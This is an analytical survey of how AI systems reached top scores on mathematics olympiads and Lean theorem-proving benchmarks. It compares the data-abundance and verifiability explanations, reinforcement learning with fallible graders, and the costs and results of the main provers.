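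The result supports the data-abundance explanation mainly because the English-language models solved the problems in hours from the original text, while the Lean systems took days and needed the problems translated first. Harmonic's Lean system still solved as many problems as Google's and OpenAI's models. Google's own results also support the explanation. Its Lean-based entry scored 28 points in 2024, with human translators and up to three days of computing, and its English-language entry scored 35 a year later within the time limit.

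The scores support only limited conclusions, however. Google and OpenAI both failed on the sixth problem, which only six of the 630 contestants solved completely. Because that problem was so much harder than the others, systems of different ability could all have solved exactly five. The systems also differed in resources as well as language, which makes the effect of language hard to isolate. OpenAI did not enter in Lean, so nobody knows how well it would have done that way, and Google announced no 2025 score for AlphaProof.

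Official grading also did not cover how the systems produced their proofs. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, use of computing power or whether people had helped. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, one of the contest's graders recalls AI company representatives at the closing party asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot from their laptops. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes and discuss the proofs with each other. The grader writes that no formal rules governed AI participation.

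### The 2026 olympiad

Kontorovich had guessed that by 2026 the leading companies would no longer bother to enter because the contest would be too easy for them. The official results did come from other companies, two of which claimed perfect scores.

| System | Did it use Lean? | Result | Who checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Celia | Not reported | 42 points | IMO organizers, according to press reports |
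| Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0 | Not reported | 42 points | IMO organizers, according to the company |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron system | No | 30 points | IMO graders, according to NVIDIA |
| Magenta with K2-Horizon-7B | Yes | All six solved | Lean, with an AI judge for the statements |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | Not reported | 42 points each | AI agents |

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. Only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Xiaohongshu's entry was the lightest model in its family. (RedNote is Xiaohongshu's English name.)

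The claims of official grading come from the companies, whereas in 2025 the IMO's president confirmed Google's score. *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), a newspaper report in Asharq Al-Awsat, adds that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had not published enough detail to compare their models' sizes, computing or numbers of attempts. If the companies' accounts are right, the scores show that AI can now solve every problem in an olympiad, but they don't show whether data or checking made the difference.

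The four perfect scores in the last row of the table come from a private test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the models, one of which was also made by Anthropic.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter unofficial test. A proof earned seven points only if it was complete and zero if any essential step was missing. An AI model other than the one that wrote the proof audited it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points when run as an agent with its developer's software and 32.0 with AutoFyn's, which would have put it above the gold cutoff of 29. The model was the same in both cases, so the training data can't explain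 the difference. A ten-point gap between two olympiad entries may therefore have little to do with either model's training data.

*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest Lean result of 2026, and its system starts with a solution in prose. One model writes this informal solution, and a second writes a Lean statement that includes the proposed answer. An AI judge compares the statement with the original problem, and a third model, the prover, tries to prove it in Lean, using the informal solution as a plan. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the error is in the mathematics, which goes back to the first model, or in the Lean code, which goes back to the prover.

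Leang and colleagues report that this solved all six problems with a first model of only 7 billion parameters. That small size is less remarkable given that the model that writes the Lean statements has 32 billion parameters and the prover could also have supplied much of the mathematics. The result is unofficial and depends on an AI judge having interpreted the problems correctly. Still, no person had to translate anything, which removes one of the main disadvantages of the Lean entries in 2024 and 2025.

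### The verifiability side's reply

A supporter of the verifiability explanation can point out that the Lean entries of 2025 came close to the natural-language ones, even though far less mathematics is written in Lean. Harmonic solved as many problems as Google and OpenAI did. If the supply of text were decisive, the Lean entries should have done far worse.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the amount of text matters, but it is weaker if the Lean systems got much of their mathematics from prose. AlphaProof began with general code and mathematical text, and Magenta writes an informal solution before it attempts a Lean proof. In that case, the shortage of Lean text mostly limits how well a system can express a proof it has already partly found, and we should expect a smaller gap.

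The other reply is that the English-language entries were also products of RL, so training on more mathematical text does not by itself explain their golds. Luong and Lockhart write that Google trained its model with new RL techniques on data that included theorem proving. OpenAI also credited general-purpose RL.

That seems right, but it doesn't obviously help the verifiability explanation. Brown said that OpenAI's new techniques made models much better at tasks that are hard to verify, and he gave olympiad proofs as the example, since they run to pages and take experts hours to grade. If his description is accurate, AI made a large advance where checking was slow and required experts, although the verifiability explanation predicts slow progress there. Google also said it gave its model a curated collection of high-quality solutions, and Brown said that OpenAI had spent months collecting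 and training on good mathematical data. Neither company published enough for outsiders to separate the effect of the data from that of the RL.

NVIDIA did publish its training recipe, in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The team started with a general-purpose model and 15,879 hard proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for contest mathematics. They had another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write, criticize and revise proofs. The resulting 414,890 training examples covered nearly all of the problems, and about 70% were judgments of proofs or judgments of those judgments. Although the problems came from people, AI wrote the proofs in this stage of training, much as AlphaProof had written most of its own.

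In a separate RL run, NVIDIA used 9,597 problems that the starting model solved in one to three out of four attempts, according to an AI judge. Choosing problems the model often solves makes an imperfect grader much more useful. A grader that is wrong 5% of the time is nearly useless when one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But if a quarter of the attempts succeed, about 86% of the proofs it accepts are valid, and if three quarters succeed, about 98% are. So a developer can do RL on prose proofs without a perfect checker, as long as the model already solves the practice problems fairly often.

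The abundance of prose probably helps most at this point. Pretraining on human mathematics raises the model's success rate enough for RL to improve it further with a fallible grader. In Lean, a model can start from a much lower success rate. Under NVIDIA's approach, however, the model gets no practice on problems it never solves. NVIDIA's system earned full marks on four of the 2026 problems but only one point each on the third and sixth, and its AI graders had given its failed proofs of those two too much credit.

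Checking also mattered after training. NVIDIA's system wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round and accepted a proof only if all 16 AI judgments of it were favourable. Moshkov and colleagues also cite Huang and Yang, who had earlier reached gold-medal level by having models already public in 2025 check and revise their own proofs. Without that procedure, several of the best public models had failed to produce a single complete solution to the 2025 problems when tested by MathArena, a site that evaluates models on new contests. The models had presumably read the same text in both cases, so the checking must account for much of the difference, even though no machine could guarantee that the checking was right.

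## The view that data and checking work together

NVIDIA's recipe and AlphaProof both used human-made mathematics and checking. Some researchers think the two can't usefully be separated. In their view, human text makes a correct attempt likely enough that a model sometimes produces one, and checking picks out that attempt so that training can make it more common. Gaël Varoquaux describes this arrangement for mathematics, where a model trained on text writes proofs and a proof checker rewards the valid ones.

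Albert Jiang wrote *I want to achieve mathematical superintelligence, so why am I doing LLMs* (2024) just after finishing a PhD on AI for formal mathematics and taking a job on natural-language reasoning at Mistral AI. He said that intelligence is almost proportional to the quantity of data times the quality of the signal that tells the learner how well it is doing. A good signal is accurate, informative and diverse. Because the two factors multiply, a huge amount of one achieves little if the other is close to zero.

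Jiang added that the product may depend on the logarithm of the amount of data. In that case, going from ten billion tokens to ten trillion would raise the product by only 30%, and improving the signals would soon help more than adding text.

He used the formula to compare how people and AI systems learn mathematics. A good teacher shows a student where an argument went wrong and gives a hint when the student is stuck. People are also good at working out which part of a solution made it succeed or fail, but they mostly do this in conversation, so little of it is online for a model to learn from. AI systems have an advantage in quantity because they can read far more mathematics than any person. Lean gives them a perfectly accurate signal, but a pass or fail doesn't convey much information.

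Jiang also doubted that checking proofs would be easier for AI than writing them. He reasoned that training data contains many proofs but few judgments of proofs, so checking could be just as hard. NVIDIA's later recipe fits this explanation, since most of its training examples were judgments.

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of a model's proofs are correct, and a grader passes 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. Then only about 15% of the accepted proofs are correct. If half the model's proofs are correct, about 95% of the accepted ones are correct.

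The grader does the same work in both cases. It multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 90/5, or 18:

```
1% correct:    1 to 99  ×  18  =  18 to 99
50% correct:   1 to 1   ×  18  =  18 to 1
```

Jiang's product has a fairly exact counterpart here. Training on text largely determines the odds before grading, and the grader's quality determines how much grading multiplies them.

A perfect checker accepts only correct proofs, however rarely the model produces one. But if one attempt in 10,000 is correct, the model needs about 10,000 attempts for each success, and a batch of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no correct proof.

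The failures teach the model very little. The essay *bits per sample* gives an upper limit on what a model can learn from one pass-or-fail result when its success rate is p:

```
−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)   bits
```

This is 1 bit when p is a half, 0.08 when p is 1%, and 0.0015 when p is one in 10,000. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that an attempt may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that in pretraining a model gains about three bits from every token. The bits from RL may be more useful because they concern the task itself, but a model gets hardly any of them until it already succeeds fairly often.

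### Does a bad grader mislead the model or only slow it down?

If only 15% of accepted proofs were correct, a model trained to copy all of them would learn mostly from wrong proofs. RL is less affected by wrongly accepted proofs because it compares attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above average. In the example, correct proofs earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so training still pushes the model towards correct proofs.

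*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works this out mathematically. In the paper's model, whether training raises or lowers accuracy depends only on J, the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here J is 0.85. Any positive J eventually leads to the same result as a perfect grader, and a lower J only makes learning slower. When the researchers added artificial errors to the rewards in a Python programming task, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

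If s is the share of attempts that are correct and q is the share that the grader accepts, their equation makes the speed of learning proportional to

```
J · s² · (1 − s)² / √(q · (1 − q))
```

Putting the grader from the example into this equation gives the last column below.

| Correct attempts | Accepted proofs that are correct | Speed-up from a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1.2 times |
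| 1 in 100 | 15% | 2.8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 26 times |

The model's starting success rate affects learning speed much more than the grader's accuracy does here. If the model gets one attempt in 100 right, replacing the fallible grader with a perfect checker would make learning about three times as fast. Keeping the fallible grader but starting from a model that succeeds half the time would make it about 300 times as fast.

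All this assumes that the grader's errors are random. Correct proofs pass only 90% of the time, so if the grader always accepts a particular wrong argument, that argument will earn more reward on average and training will favour it. This is a realistic worry for proofs written in prose, where several models can share the same misconception.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the kind of error seems to matter. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on basic Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of attempts. With 20% of the groups reversed, the final score was within about one percentage point of the score with accurate tests, although a loss of about three points was within the uncertainty. When AI judges replaced the tests, the best score was 0.87 with a large judge and 0.70 with a small one,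 compared with 0.90 with the real tests. They ran each judge only once. The model already scored 0.49 before this training, so we can learn little from the experiment about problems that a model almost never solves.

### When correct attempts are too rare

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use coverage to explain how reading text makes a correct attempt more likely. Coverage is roughly how much probability a pretrained model gives to good answers. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for a method that draws many answers and keeps the best to succeed. For RL, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their theory also shows how learning to predict the next token can improve coverage, if the training text contains good answers often enough.

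In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a toy task that rewarded a model for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before RL and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it and learned nothing. Extra training on text containing the quotation then raised Qwen3-8B's starting rate to 43%, which allowed RL with the same reward to raise it to 100%.

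Better checking can also make up for a low success rate. Clay and colleagues tested this on one AIME problem with a model that was right 4% of the time. Its success rate reached only 10% when they rewarded it for the final answer, but 92% when they also gave partial credit for five steps towards the solution. They had to know the solution to write that marking scheme, so nobody can write one for an open problem, though a prover might get something similar by breaking the theorem into lemmas.

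### Easy and hard problems

If data and checking multiply each other's effects, we should expect natural-language proof to lead on problems that models often solve, because a fallible grader is good enough there and models have more prose to learn from. Formal proof should catch up as problems get harder, because a perfect checker helps more when success is rare. On the hardest problems, neither approach can start to improve without more text, easier practice problems or some form of partial credit.

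But a shortage of Lean text also makes a correct Lean proof less likely. Suppose the shortage makes Lean attempts succeed a tenth as often as prose attempts. By Rad and colleagues' equation, prose with the fallible grader would still improve faster than Lean if one prose attempt in 100 were correct. If one in 10,000 were correct, the two would improve at about the same rate.

So far, formal proof has not caught up on harder problems. In *FATE*, Jiedong Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) tested models on three sets of algebra problems. The best Lean score was 63% on textbook exercises, 3% on graduate-level problems and zero on problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams. *MA-ProofBench* showed the same pattern in analysis. GPT-5.5's Lean score was about two-thirds lower on the doctoral theorems than on the undergraduate ones, while GLM-5.1's prose score was only a sixth lower.

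These results count against the prediction, but not decisively, because less Lean text tends to exist for harder mathematics. In the hardest *FATE* set, 38% of the problems needed definitions that Mathlib lacked. Extra Lean text seems to help even when the checker is perfect. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), training on Lean from research projects raised the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20%. A fair test would compare easy and hard theorems that Mathlib supports equally well. It would also have to allow for the shortage of prose about research-level mathematics. Yang and colleagues point out that models working at this level can't find solutions to similar problems online.

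### Why developers mix the two routes

If each factor is weak without the other, developers should want both, and in practice they use both.

Natural-language models train partly on problems with final answers. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that these problems are hard to check without an answer key, because judging an answer is then almost as hard as solving the problem. The model has no key for a new problem, but RL has rewarded it for noticing its own mistakes and starting again, which should help with proofs too.

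Provers usually start from models trained on prose, as AlphaProof did, and many also reason in prose. In *FATE*, every model whose reasoning was visible wrote a full informal proof before attempting the Lean version, without being told to. *MathCoPilot* (2026) found that asking for a natural-language proof first raised success in Lean by 14 percentage points for Gemini and GPT models and 19 for Claude Opus. But on one problem about an integral, all three models found the right argument and none could complete it in Lean.

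Lean can also improve natural-language proofs. *Thoughts on Informal and Formal Reasoning*, a blog post from the summer of 2025, describes writing an informal sketch of just the step that Lean can't complete, then translating the sketch back into Lean. A formal counterexample can show that the whole plan was wrong.

The same researchers often work on both routes. The abstract of the Princeton University talk *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* describes both a Lean prover and a system that did well on a test of olympiad proofs for $20 to $30 per problem.

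This mixing makes it hard to credit a system's success to one factor. The most useful experiments remove a single component, as *MathCoPilot* did when it removed the prose step.

### Does skill carry over?

The argument so far assumes that each kind of proof has its own text and checker. But a model might get better at Lean because it got better at something else, such as programming. In that case, the amount of Lean text and the quality of Lean's checking would matter less than the model's general ability.

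Some results from general coding agents point this way. In *AIProver* (2026), Claude Code completed 41.9% of tasks that involved turning research mathematics into Lean, while the open-weight systems tested all scored below 4%. A specialized Lean system completed 36.7% alone, and Claude Code assisted by that system completed 79.8%. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Code with added instructions for Lean solved 136 of 183 proofs about computer programs, and Harmonic's specialized Aristotle solved 132. However, outsiders don't know how much Lean Claude was trained on, and the large gain from adding the specialized system in *AIProver* suggests that general skill was not enough.

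GLM-5.1 is the clearest counterexample, since its skill at proving the *MA-ProofBench* theorems in prose hardly carried over to Lean at all.

Experiments give mixed results on whether RL in one domain improves a model in others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with an AI model supplying the reward, improved small models at maths nearly as much as RL on maths with checkable answers. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), training models to choose between maths solutions also helped them choose between programs, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training often made models worse at coding. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) suggests that results may differ partly because carry-over depends on how common a domain is in pretraining text. Maths, code and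 science gained most from training in other domains, while logic puzzles and other tasks that are rarer in pretraining text gained little.

The best evidence for this explanation would be a model that improved at one kind of proof after training only on the other. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) comes fairly close. Its models learned to find counterexamples that a program could check, and RL raised their score on ordinary maths problems from 55% to 65%. Those problems had final answers, though, so we still don't know whether RL in Lean would improve proofs in prose. If a model kept getting better in prose while its Lean score stayed flat, that would count against the idea that skill at one kind of proof carries over to the other.

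### Do results follow money and effort?

Natural-language proof may also have pulled ahead because the richest laboratories worked on it. Albert Jiang gave this as a reason for changing fields. He expected the leading developers to avoid formal mathematics until it became the easiest way forward, and he warned that newer general-purpose models could make research done without them obsolete. He still thought formal tools would be crucial. OpenAI declined the Lean contest in 2025, so its lack of a Lean score reflected a choice about what to work on, which fits this explanation.

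Some work on Lean depends on donors. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), for example, had support from the AI for Math Fund, whose founding donor is the trading firm XTX Markets. But one grant is weak evidence of total spending, and laboratories don't publish how they divide their budgets between formal and natural-language proof.

Even if they did, the figures would be hard to interpret. Laboratories spend money where they expect progress, which may be where text is plentiful or answers are easy to check, so spending and results would rise together whichever explanation was right. A change in spending for an unrelated reason, such as a large donation for Lean or a commercial decision to sell checked software, would be more informative. If formal proof then improved quickly, with no new human-written Lean and the same checker, that would support the investment explanation.

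A small team repeatedly beating well-funded rivals would count against this view, as would large increases in spending that brought little improvement. AlphaProof already provides one example of the latter, since vastly more computing helped it only slightly with combinatorics.

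## How far provers have overcome the shortage of Lean data

The researchers who released PutnamBench in July 2024 could prove only one of its 640 Lean problems with the methods they tried, one of them told the Lean community. By the end of September 2026, five systems were reported to have proved every problem in the collection, which had grown to 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), a paper on autoformalization. So on problems of this kind, the shortage of human-written Lean did not hold formal proof back for long. It is less clear whether Lean's checker made up for the missing text or provers got what they needed from mathematics in prose.

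### Where the two main benchmarks stand

Developers have mostly measured provers on two collections of contest problems. miniF2F has 488 high-school-level problems in Lean, including some from the IMO, and developers usually report scores on the 244 set aside for testing. PutnamBench is harder, with problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates from 1962 onwards. *Pythagoras-Prover* lists their topics, which range from algebra and analysis to probability and set theory. PutnamBench's creators published no proofs, to keep them out of training data, but prose solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find.

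A prover usually gets many attempts at each problem and succeeds if Lean accepts any one of them. This is reasonable because Lean can identify a valid proof without human help, but a score means little without the number of attempts or the amount of computing used.

Both benchmarks are now nearly useless for comparing the best systems. On miniF2F, the best score rose from 88.9% in April 2025 to 99.6% in July 2025, and Mistral AI reported 100% a year later. On PutnamBench, the best published result rose from 49 problems in April 2025 to 331 in July, 580 in December and 668 in January 2026. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence claimed on its *Aleph prover* page to have solved all 672, at an average of six hours and $74 per problem. The most expensive proof cost $1,469.

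Lean now hosts a leaderboard on which Axiom Math's prover came first, with 264 problems solved. The leaderboard is meant for problems that can be stated mostly with definitions already in Mathlib, preferably ones with a published prose proof. Epoch AI tracks ProofBench, which gives AI models 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, along with tools for searching Mathlib. Both tests are harder than PutnamBench, but they too mostly avoid the shortage of definitions in Mathlib.

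### How developers make the missing proofs

The standard method resembles AlphaProof's. Developers translate problems into Lean statements, the model tries to prove them, and it retrains on the proofs that Lean accepts. Researchers call this loop expert iteration. It doesn't help with theorems that the model never proves.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, dealt with this by splitting hard theorems into parts. They first had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, think about the theorem in prose and write an outline in Lean with the difficult steps left blank. For the claim that the square of an even number is divisible by 4, such an outline might look like this:

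```
theorem four_dvd_square (a : ℤ) (ha : Even a) : 4 ∣ a ^ 2 := by
  have h1 : ∃ r : ℤ, a = 2 * r := by sorry
  have h2 : ∀ r : ℤ, (2 * r) ^ 2 = 4 * r ^ 2 := by sorry
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := h1
  rw [hr, h2]
  exact dvd_mul_right 4 (r ^ 2)
```

Each `have` line states a smaller claim, and `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts instead of a proof. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the two claims even before they are proved. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to prove each claim separately. If it proves both, their proofs can be combined into a complete proof of a theorem that the smaller prover could not prove directly.

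Ren and colleagues paired several hundred of these proofs with the prose reasoning that had led to them, and fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on the pairs. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. In each round, it wrote 32 attempted proofs for each of 256 theorems, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. They also used the smaller claims as training problems.

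Splitting a proof into lemmas lets a prover succeed in far fewer attempts. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and the prover gets each one right in a fifth of its attempts. It would need about 3,125 attempts on average to write the whole proof at once, but only about 25 in total if Lean checks each lemma separately.

This trick depends on an accurate checker. The grader from the previous section passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. About 82% of the lemmas it accepts would be correct, and if its mistakes are independent, all five would be correct only about 37% of the time.

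A perfect checker also changes which problems are worth training on. NVIDIA, which used AI graders for its prose proofs, trained on problems that its model solved in a quarter to three quarters of its attempts. For *Seed-Prover* (2025), ByteDance instead threw out problems that its prover solved more than a quarter of the time. We should expect this if Lean's accuracy lets a model learn from rare successes. For version 1.5, ByteDance also removed problems that the model could not prove under any prompt.

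Lean's error messages help as well. Seed-Prover uses them to revise failed proofs, and it saves any proved lemmas for later attempts. With this kind of revision, it solved one problem from the 2022 IMO using the equivalent of 64 to 256 complete proof attempts, compared with 8,192 without revision.

However, Lean can confirm only that an outline's lemmas would imply the theorem, not that they are true or any easier to prove. ByteDance therefore trained the model that writes outlines in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, one of the strongest Lean systems of 2025, partly with the kind of fallible grading that Lean is supposed to make unnecessary. An outline earned a reward only if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, and AI models working in natural language judged the lemmas true and the plan useful.

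### The main provers compared

The table gives the best result that each developer or a later paper reported. An H20-day is one Nvidia H20 chip running for one day.

| Prover | Model | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | 88.9% in 8,192 attempts | 49 of 658 in 1,024 attempts |
| Kimina-Prover, 2025 | 72 billion parameters | 92.2% with test-time RL (87.7% in 1,024 attempts without it) | 10 of 657 in 192 attempts (7-billion version) |
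| Goedel-Prover-V2, August 2025 | 32 billion parameters | 92.6% in 1,024 attempts | 86 of 644 in 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Not named by ByteDance | 99.6% | 331 of 657 with 18 H20-days per problem |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 | Further training of Seed-Prover | Not reported | 580 of 660 with 10 H20-days per problem |
| Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 | Mistral Small 4 family, 119 billion parameters | 100% | 587 of 672 in 8 long attempts |

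Leanstral 1.5 is probably the strongest open prover of 2026 that is a single trained model. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) announcement reports a cost of about $4 per PutnamBench problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* page, the model uses only 6.5 billion of its parameters for each token, which helps explain the low cost. Mistral reports that Leanstral solved seven more problems than Seed-Prover 1.5, but ByteDance tested Seed-Prover on a version of PutnamBench with 12 fewer problems, and the two solved about the same share.

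Developers rarely publish the number of synthetic proofs used to train each system, which would be the most useful figure for judging how far synthetic proofs have replaced human ones. DeepSeek's several hundred outlined proofs are only part of its training set, and ByteDance gives no total. Kripner and Straka (2026) note in *NanoProof* that the stronger open provers were released without their training data or the software that produced it.

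The table also shows that a perfect checker and a good supply of attempts are not enough. Increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 8,192 raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on miniF2F only from 82.4% to 88.9%. As late as April 2026, the best PutnamBench result among provers of about 32 billion parameters was 110 solved problems, according to *Compile to Compress* (2026).

The provers that did much better let a model work on a proof for a long time, splitting it up and revising it. Leanstral 1.5 is the clearest example, because Mistral tested it with different limits on the length of each attempt. It solved 44 PutnamBench problems with 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 with 200,000, 493 with 1 million and 587 with 4 million. A long attempt helps only if the model can tell which parts of its work are sound, and Lean provides this feedback after every step.

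### What reasoning in prose adds

All of these provers have a perfect checker, so the differences between them must have another cause. One possible cause is how well they reason in natural language before they write Lean.

Ren and colleagues tested this by running the same models in two modes, one where the model reasons in prose before writing the Lean proof and one where it writes the proof straight away.

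| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | miniF2F, 8,192 attempts | PutnamBench, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, with prose reasoning | 88.9% | 49 |
| Large model, without | 78.3% | 16 |
| Small model, with prose reasoning | 82.0% | 11 |
| Small model, without | 75.0% | 23 |

Reasoning tripled the large model's score on PutnamBench. It also made the outputs about nine times as long, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the extra computing can't explain the result. On miniF2F, the large model did better in 32 attempts with reasoning than in 8,192 without it, even though the attempts without reasoning produced about 29 times as much text in total.

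On PutnamBench, however, the small model did better without reasoning. Much of its success in that mode came from one technique that the large model never used, which relied on two Mathlib tools for the sizes of sets. The result looks more like a lucky discovery in training than a sign that reasoning hurts.

Another of their comparisons comes close to the clean test described at the start, because both models came from DeepSeek-V3. On 15 problems from the AIME contest, the general-purpose model answered 8 correctly in natural language, taking the most common answer from 16 responses, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 6 in Lean. But the prover was given the answers and had 512 attempts, while the general-purpose model had to find the answers and nobody checked its arguments. With so few problems, we can conclude little from a difference of two, except that training in Lean had brought the prover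 fairly close.

The most informative experiment used *Hilbert*, a system developed at Apple and the University of California San Diego (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025). It combines a general-purpose model, called the reasoner, with a specialized Lean prover. The prover first tries the theorem four times. If every attempt fails, the reasoner searches Mathlib for useful results, writes a prose proof and turns it into a Lean outline with the steps left unproved. The prover then tries each step, and the reasoner tries any that the prover can't prove. Any step that neither can prove gets its own outline, up to five levels deep.

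Because the two models are separate, the researchers could swap one and keep the other.

| Reasoner | Lean prover | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 99.2% | 462 of 660 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 94.7% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 90.8% | 88 of 660 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, small model | 98.4% | Not tested |

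Replacing OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while keeping the same Lean prover and checker, raised the PutnamBench score more than fivefold. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86 problems alone, so gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing. Replacing the Lean prover with a much smaller one lowered the miniF2F score by less than a percentage point, although scores were already so high that there was little room for a difference.

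This is strong evidence that general ability mattered more than specialized training in Lean, but weaker evidence that the ability was mathematical. The reasoner also writes the Lean outlines and some of the short proofs, so gpt-oss-120b may have failed because it was bad at Lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not good at writing whole Lean proofs either. It had reached only 49.1% on miniF2F in 16,384 attempts without an outline or a partner.

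*Hilbert* also shows that little of the remaining problem was knowledge of Mathlib. Without its search tool, the system's best miniF2F score fell only from 99.2% to 97.9%, though it needed over 50% more calls to the reasoner. Splitting problems into parts made a bigger difference. The prover alone solved 75%, and two levels of outlines raised that to 98.4%.

ByteDance's results support the same conclusion as Apple's, but less clearly. The Lean-writing part of Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 359 PutnamBench problems alone, and the full system, with its prose prover and outline writer, solved 580. The full system also used more computing, which may by itself explain some of the 221 extra solutions.

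FormalMATH, a 2025 benchmark of Lean problems, found that provers that reason before writing a proof did worse when given a human-written solution sketch. People leave out steps that seem obvious to them and may choose a method that is awkward in Lean. In the experiments where prose helped, the model had usually written it for itself. This suggests that provers benefit much more from having learned to reason in prose than from being given someone else's solution.

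Leanstral 1.5 is the main evidence that a prover may not need a separate natural-language model. Mistral reports that it matched Seed-Prover 1.5 on PutnamBench without prose proofs to guide it. But Leanstral belongs to a general-purpose model family, so it had presumably learned plenty of mathematics from prose before its training in Lean.

### Are specialist provers still needed?

In mid-2025, specialised provers were clearly ahead of general-purpose models. Seed-Prover proved 81.8% of problems from recent Lean projects, many with unfamiliar definitions, while OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini proved 44.3%. On the January 2026 PutnamBench leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), GPT-5 solved 28 problems with one attempt and ten uses of Lean's tools, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86.

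General-purpose models did much better when they could work as agents, editing files and running Lean. In December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* tested simple setups for coding agents, the best of which found 213 PutnamBench proofs. Delta Prover had already reached 95.9% on miniF2F using Gemini 2.5 Pro without a specialist prover. Gemini alone scored 49.1% with the same budget of 16,384 calls, so the gain came from splitting the theorems and using Lean's feedback.

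The December 2025 Putnam competition was a useful test because nobody could have trained on its problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* page reports that its system proved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other 4 over the following days. The third problem took 165 minutes and 8 million tokens, and its proof ran to 1,333 lines. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 within nine hours. AxiomProver is a group of cooperating agents, so we can't credit its success to a specialist model. But the result makes it unlikely that high scores on PutnamBench come mainly from memorized solutions.

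Mistral made the most direct comparison of cost in March 2026, when it released the first Leanstral. It used tasks from the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a model has to complete proofs and write correct definitions. These are the costs and scores in Mistral AI's *Leanstral* announcement:

| Model | Cost of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $549 | 23.7 |
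| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,650 | 39.6 |
| Leanstral, 1 attempt | $18 | 21.9 |
| Leanstral, 2 attempts | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral, 16 attempts | $290 | 31.9 |

Opus was the best of these models and by far the most expensive. More attempts could not bring Leanstral level with Opus, since doubling them from 8 to 16 raised its score by less than a point. Leanstral 1.5 overtook Opus in July, scoring 43.2 in eight attempts at a seventh of the cost. In a single attempt it scored 28.9, well below Opus.

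Mistral designed and ran this test with its own agent software, which may have suited Leanstral better than Claude. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.6. But the pattern makes sense, because when Lean can check which attempt works, a cheap model that gets several tries can outperform a better model that gets only one.

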